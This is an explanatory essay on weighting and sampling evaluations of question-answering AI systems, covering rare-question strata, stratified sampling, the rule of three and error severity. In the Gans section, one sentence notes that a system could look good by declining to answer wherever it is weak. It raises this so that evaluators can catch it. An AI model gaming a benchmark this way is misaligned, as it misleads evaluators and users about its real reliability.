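Equal weights suit someone who wants a broad picture of what a system can do and has no idea what people will ask it. They cover the range of frequencies evenly, just as an even spread of items covers the range of difficulty. They also make one tail question count as much as 16 head questions, because the tail gets the same weight as the head with a sixteenth of the traffic.

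A regulator might look at the score on the worst stratum to make sure that no group of users gets very poor answers. The other strata don't affect this measure, so a system that scored 71% on every stratum would rank above System B.

A local historian who asks mostly about obscure people should use their own mix of questions. A newspaper might prefer the expected loss, because readers and editors will catch a wrong date for a famous battle but may never catch one for a forgotten mayor. The factor of ten is only an illustration. Errors on rare questions could also do less harm than others, if fewer people act on them.

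System A's lead under traffic weights is fragile. System B has the lower expected loss once a tail error is 1.15 times as harmful as any other error. It also has the higher accuracy if tail questions make up more than 5.7% of traffic instead of 5%, with the head and middle in the same proportion to each other. Few operators know their traffic or the relative harm of errors that precisely.

### Fields that already weight rare items

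Researchers in extreme classification have given extra weight to rare items for years. Their software picks a few correct labels for a document, such as the categories of a Wikipedia article, from a list that can run to hundreds of thousands. In one common dataset, 4% of the labels account for 80% of label assignments, so software that ignored rare labels could still score very well.

The usual score is precision at $k$, the share of the software's top $k$ labels that are right. In 2016, Jain, Prabhu and Varma proposed a version that divides each right label by its propensity, $p_j$, the chance that someone recorded label $j$ when it applied:

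$$\text{PSP@}k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top }k} \frac{\tilde y_j}{p_j}.$$

Here $\tilde y_j$ is 1 if the dataset lists the label and 0 if it doesn't. A correct label with a propensity of 0.9 adds 1.1 points before dividing by $k$, and one with a propensity of 0.2 adds 5. The formula was meant to correct for missing labels, since nobody has checked all 500,000 or so Wikipedia categories against each article. At one second per category, that would take almost six days per article. Because the formula gives rare labels lower propensities, other researchers began using the score to measure performance on rare labels.

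Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues (2022) argue in *On Missing Labels, Long-tails and Propensities in Extreme Multi-label Classification* that a formula for missing labels cannot justify giving rare labels extra credit. Correcting for missing labels is an attempt to recover the software's true precision, while giving rare labels extra credit is a preference.

They also show that the correction can produce impossible scores. Precision cannot exceed 100%, but one program's corrected precision was 197% on a Wikipedia dataset and 326% on an Amazon one. Researchers usually divide by the highest possible score, which brings these figures down to about 30% and hides the problem. The formula for $p_j$ also depends on the size of the dataset. Copying the whole dataset repeatedly would push every propensity towards 1, although copying cannot add any missing labels.

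Suppose a test of language models has equal numbers of head, middle and tail questions. To recover traffic-weighted accuracy, each tail question needs a weight of 0.15, because tail questions' share of the test is nearly seven times their share of traffic. If the evaluator considers a tail error ten times as harmful as other errors, the weight becomes 1.5. A reader who saw only the 1.5 could not tell how much of it corrected for sampling and how much reflected the evaluator's judgment, so a report should give the two factors separately.

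As alternatives, Schultheis and colleagues suggest openly choosing weights that reflect how much each label matters, scoring each label separately and averaging the scores, or measuring the share of labels that the software gets right at least once.

Researchers who study recommendation software often avoid the problem by reporting results for popular and less popular items separately. In *TailSpec-EASE*, Shen (2026) ranked the items in four datasets (films, books, music and local businesses) by how many people had used them. The top 20% of items formed the head, the next 30% the middle and the bottom 50% the tail. Shen's program found more tail items than a leading neural network on all four datasets. It was slightly less accurate overall on the local businesses, so an evaluator who saw only the overall score there would have judged it worse and missed its advantage on tail items.

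Shen also used a selection rule that developers of language models could adopt. Among the settings whose overall score was within 1% of the best, the rule selected the one that did best on the tail. It would select System B from the two invented systems, because System B is only 0.15 points less accurate overall and is 20 points more accurate on the tail.

### How many rare questions to sample

An evaluator who draws 1,000 questions at random from System A's traffic will get about 50 tail questions. If $n_s$ is the number of questions from a stratum, the margin of error for its accuracy, at 95% confidence, is

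$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a_s(1-a_s)}{n_s}},$$

which comes to 14 points for 50 tail questions. The true tail accuracy of 50% could easily show up as 40% or 60%.

The evaluator can instead decide in advance how many questions to draw from each stratum, which statisticians call stratified sampling. The overall accuracy is then the sum of the strata's measured accuracies, each multiplied by its share of traffic, and its standard error (the typical size of its random error) is

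$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_s w_s^2\,\frac{a_s(1-a_s)}{n_s}}.$$

| How the evaluator draws 1,000 questions | Head / middle / tail | Margin for the tail | Standard error overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from traffic | about 800 / 150 / 50 | 14 points | 0.77 points |
| Equal thirds | 333 / 333 / 333 | 5 points | 0.69 points |
| Best split for the overall score | 588 / 281 / 131 | 9 points | 0.60 points |

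With equal thirds, the margin for the tail falls to about 5 points, and the overall score also becomes slightly more precise. Random draws waste effort on too many head questions, since System A gets nearly all of them right and the 800th adds little information. They also leave the mix of questions to chance, so a sample with 60 tail questions instead of 50 makes the system look worse than it is. The last row uses Neyman allocation, which draws from each stratum in proportion to its share of traffic multiplied by the standard deviation of its results.

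Dividing the sample equally among the three strata can make the overall score less precise. System B makes twice as many errors on head questions, which carry most of the weight, so an equal split would raise its overall standard error from 0.78 to 0.91 points. For a system that was equally accurate on every stratum, the standard error would rise by about 40%. An evaluator who does not know what error rates to expect could run a small pilot before choosing the split.

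Stratified sampling helps most in comparisons between systems. If the two invented systems answered separate random samples of traffic, each would need about 200,000 questions to bring the margin of error down to the 0.15-point overall gap between them. About 45 tail questions each would bring it down to the 20-point gap on the tail.

A sample with many tail questions can also serve more readers. The local historian could reweight the published results to their own mix of 20% head, 30% middle and 50% tail questions. If the sample were 1,000 random questions, the resulting estimate for System A would have a margin of error of about 7 points, because half of it would depend on 50 tail answers. If the 1,000 questions were split equally among head, middle and tail, the margin would be about 3 points.

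### What a test without failures shows

Sometimes a system gets every rare question on a test right. The formula for the margin of error then gives zero, which is plainly wrong, since another question might have produced an error. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of no errors in $n$ independent questions is $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

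$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as about 6% after 50 right answers out of 50. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the formal version of the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that ruling out an error rate of 1% takes 299 questions without a failure. To get that many tail questions by sampling System A's traffic at random, an evaluator would need about 6,000 questions in total. Ruling out an error rate of one in a thousand on tail questions would take about 60,000.

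Kaur also considers how far a test with no failures should change someone's mind. Suppose a person is unsure whether a system fails on 1% of questions or 0.5%. A run of 138 questions without a failure should halve the odds of the higher rate, and a run of 458 should cut them to a tenth. But if the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 questions without a failure reduce the odds of the higher rate by only 23%, so a clean test of a given size is weaker evidence when the failures are rarer.

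These calculations treat the test questions as independent draws from the questions people ask. Ten rewordings of one question are not ten independent questions. More seriously, the test questions may not resemble those in real use. Three hundred right answers to neatly worded questions with well-documented answers are very little evidence of reliability on misspelled questions or questions that no good web page answers, and another thousand neat questions would not help. Kaur therefore treats representativeness and sample size as separate requirements.

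### Adjusting a test to match its use

If an evaluator knows how a test's mix of questions differs from real use, weights can correct for it afterwards. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, derive a way to do this when checking answers is expensive. Let $y_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\rho_i$ be the share of real use that questions of that kind make up, divided by their share of the test. The weighted accuracy is then

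$$\bar y = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i\, y_i}{\sum_i \rho_i}.$$

Their method also uses cheap signals, such as the score another AI model gives an answer. Suppose experts check only some of the answers, the set $L$, while the AI model scores all the answers, the set $T$. The estimate becomes

$$\hat A = \bar y_L - \beta\,(\bar s_L - \bar s_T),$$

where $\bar s_L$ and $\bar s_T$ are the weighted average scores for the checked answers and for all the answers. If the checked answers scored an average of 0.80 and all the answers 0.76, the experts probably happened to get some of the easier questions, so the estimate should come down. With $\beta$ at 0.9 and a measured accuracy of 70%, it falls to 66.4%. An AI model that is too generous by the same amount everywhere does no harm, because its generosity cancels out of the difference. The choice of $\beta$ affects mainly how precise the estimate is.

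Zhang and colleagues tested a related use of the method on three models and eight benchmarks, with 500 questions per benchmark. They estimated how accuracy varied with features such as difficulty, school grade or question length. With 50 to 200 checked answers, the method cut squared error by a factor of about 5.5 compared with using the checked answers alone. The next best method cut it by a factor of 2.6.

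This probably overstates the benefit for new questions, because the experiments estimated each model's accuracy on the same 500 questions. For the wider population of questions, the theory limits the gain to the total number of questions divided by the number with checked answers, which is 2.5 when experts check 200 of 500. The experiments also did not test the deployment-weighted version or sort questions by how often people ask them.

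The deployment-weighted version needs known weights, and it assumes that a system is as accurate on tail questions in the test as in use. If the test contains no questions of some kind, weighting cannot make up for their absence. The cheap signals may also be least helpful on the tail, since an AI model that scores answers may not know the obscure facts either. In that case the method should give roughly the same estimate as the experts' checks alone, so the evaluator would still need many expert-checked tail answers.

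#### The bridge and the benchmark

Gans extends his theory of the uneven bridge to benchmarks. Many benchmarks average over subjects and give each one the same weight, much as an engineer might average the spans of a bridge. If people's tasks are spread evenly along the bridge, the average span under their feet is longer than the engineer's average by a factor of

$$1 + \text{CV}^2,$$

where CV is the standard deviation of the spans divided by their mean. For the bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres, CV is 0.6 and the factor is 1.36. In the theory, the average squared error that users experience exceeds the benchmark's by the same factor. A company that buys a system on the strength of its benchmark average may therefore find that its staff are worse off relying on it.

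The theory also shows how a benchmark can misdirect developers. Adding a pylon lowers the engineer's average by the same amount wherever the developer puts it. To someone walking across, a pylon in the middle of an 8-metre span is worth 16 times as much as one in the middle of a 2-metre span. A developer who only tries to improve the benchmark average has no reason to choose the longer span.

Gans proposes that evaluators supplement the usual average with a measure of how much scores vary between subjects, such as the score of the subject at the 10th percentile. If they have usage data, they should also publish scores reweighted for a few typical settings, such as consumer chat, office work and coding. They should report the results of a test for rare or serious failures separately from the average. If a system can decline to answer, they should say how often it does, since it could otherwise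 look good by declining wherever it is weak.

Reweighting by usage is not enough to protect rare questions, because real queries are spread unevenly over subjects, whereas Gans assumes an even spread. For System A, replacing equal weights with traffic weights would raise the score from 77.7% to 93.65% and again hide its weakness on rare questions. Of Gans's three additions, the variation between subjects and the separate test of failures would do more to reveal that weakness.

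### Errors that differ in severity

The expected loss used an invented penalty for tail errors. Evaluators could base the penalty on evidence by grading how serious a system's errors are. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) did this for 21 open models and 10,000 questions on subjects including law, biology and finance. It scored each answer from 0 for correct to 4 for confident invention. A slightly imprecise answer scored 0.5 or 1 and still counted as an error, which is partly why the models' error rates were as high as 50–66%.

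To summarise how quickly errors become rarer as they become more serious, Wang borrowed a formula from the study of earthquakes. If $N(m)$ is the number of errors with a severity of at least $m$, then

$$\log_{10} N(m) = a - b\,m.$$

When $b$ is 1, errors at least one point more severe are a tenth as common. When $b$ is 0.5, they are about a third as common, so a low $b$ means that a larger share of a model's errors are serious.

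With human scoring, 85 of the 210 pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different values of $b$. With AI models as judges, only 31 pairs did. In the leading example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were both wrong 58.6% of the time, but $b$ was 0.66 for DeepSeek and 1.12 for Ministral.

The values of $b$ are hard to compare because they cover different ranges of errors for different models. In the results from AI judges, DeepSeek's value describes all of its errors, while Ministral's describes only those with a severity of 2.5 or more. When Wang used the same starting point for every model, between 22 and 38 pairs differed at starting points from 1.5 to 2.5, but only 2 differed at a starting point of 3. Counting the errors with a severity of at least 3 is a simpler and more convincing test, and it showed a statistically significant difference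 in 58 pairs with similar error rates.

Wang also tried to predict how many serious errors each model would make on hard questions from its errors on easy ones. The predictions ranked the models only roughly in the right order (a correlation of 0.44). They were too low by a factor of more than 1.5 for 17 of the 21 models, and too high by that much for none. This is fairly direct evidence that judging a system by its errors on easy questions can make it look safer than it is on hard ones, though Wang did not sort questions by how often people ask them.

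An AI model wrote all the questions, and the study included no leading commercial models. The rankings also depended on fine distinctions in severity, since merging the nine levels into five changed the order of the models almost completely. Evaluators would do better to publish the number of serious errors in each stratum, with examples, than to rely on $b$.

### Objections

#### Traffic data are private and keep changing

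Outside evaluators cannot calculate traffic weights without a company's query logs, but they can still show how overall accuracy changes with those weights. If rare queries' share of traffic could be anywhere from 2% to 15%, System A's overall accuracy would be between 89.1% and 95.0%, and System B's between 91.0% and 94.2%. Neither system is clearly better overall, but System B's accuracy varies less with the share of rare queries.

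Queries also move between strata. For example, hardly anyone had asked Google how many rocks to eat before its answer became famous. An evaluator can account for these shifts by dating the weights and recalculating them regularly.

More seriously, a system's failures can change its traffic. Vafa and colleagues pointed out that people choose what to ask a model based on what they think it can do. If failures led System A's users to ask fewer rare questions, and the tail shrank from 5% of traffic to 2%, traffic-weighted accuracy would rise from 93.65% to 95.0% even though the system had not improved. An operator should therefore also publish the score calculated with an earlier year's weights.

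#### The strata are arbitrary

The boundaries between head and tail are arbitrary, so an evaluator could choose ones that make a favoured system look better. Wang (2023), in *Exploring Popularity Bias in Session-based Recommendation*, compared a simple recommendation program with a neural network. On data from two online shops, the two were almost equal overall, but the neural network gained an advantage as the items became less popular. This trend held as the boundary between popular and unpopular items moved. On music data, the neural network led by about the same amount at every level of popularity.

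The objection is therefore a reason to check several boundaries and choose the main ones before seeing any results. It does little to justify publishing only an average, which also depends on an arbitrary choice of questions.

Small strata create a different problem for the worst-stratum measure. Suppose a system is 90% accurate on each of 20 strata, and an evaluator tests 50 questions from each. The lowest of the 20 scores will average about 81% by chance alone. A worst-stratum score therefore needs either a margin of error that accounts for the number of strata or a second test of the lowest-scoring stratum.

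#### Answer keys for rare questions are less reliable

Obscure facts have fewer sources, so the answer key is more likely to be wrong about them. Giving the tail more weight also gives these errors more weight. Each percentage point of tail questions with a wrong answer in the key can shift the overall score by a third of a point under equal weights, compared with a twentieth of a point under traffic weights.

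A large difference between two systems can be real even if a fair number of the official answers are wrong. If both systems answer the same tail questions and System B comes out 20 points ahead, more than a tenth of the official answers would have to be wrong before System A could actually be better. Evaluators should be much less confident in small differences on the tail. They should spend most of their checking on tail questions and publish the share they could not settle. Deleting those questions would make the tail look easier than it is, because users also ask questions that have no good source.

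#### Most people ask common questions

Traffic weights count every query equally, which is a good argument for using them. Out of 10,000 questions, System A gets 160 common questions wrong and System B gets 320 wrong, so someone who asks only common questions would see twice as many errors from System B. Common questions can also be the most serious ones, such as what to do about chest pain. An evaluator who gives rare questions extra weight is asking many people to accept slightly worse answers so that a few get much better ones, and should explain why.

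This is a convincing case for weighting the overall score by traffic by default. It doesn't justify publishing that score alone, because that would hide performance on rare questions.

### What a report should publish

A useful report on a question-answering system would include:

- how the evaluator measured frequency, over what period, and where the boundaries between strata lie;
- how the evaluator chose the questions, and whether they keep the wording that users typed;
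- the number of right, wrong and declined answers in each stratum, with margins of error, or the upper limit from the rule of three where there were no errors;
- each stratum's share of traffic, or a plausible range if nobody outside the company knows it;
- the number of serious errors in each stratum, and any costs the evaluator assigned to them, separately from the traffic weights;
- the share of questions in each stratum without a settled answer.

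For the two invented systems, with 333 questions from each stratum, the central table of such a report might look like this.

| Stratum | Share of traffic | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 80% | 98% ± 1.5 | 96% ± 2.1 |
| Middle | 15% | 85% ± 3.8 | 88% ± 3.5 |
| Tail | 5% | 50% ± 5.4 | 70% ± 4.9 |
| Traffic-weighted total | 100% | 93.7% ± 1.4 | 93.5% ± 1.8 |

Although the systems' total scores are too close to tell them apart, their scores on rare questions differ enough to do so. The operator, the newspaper and the local historian could each use the first three rows to work out which system suits them.
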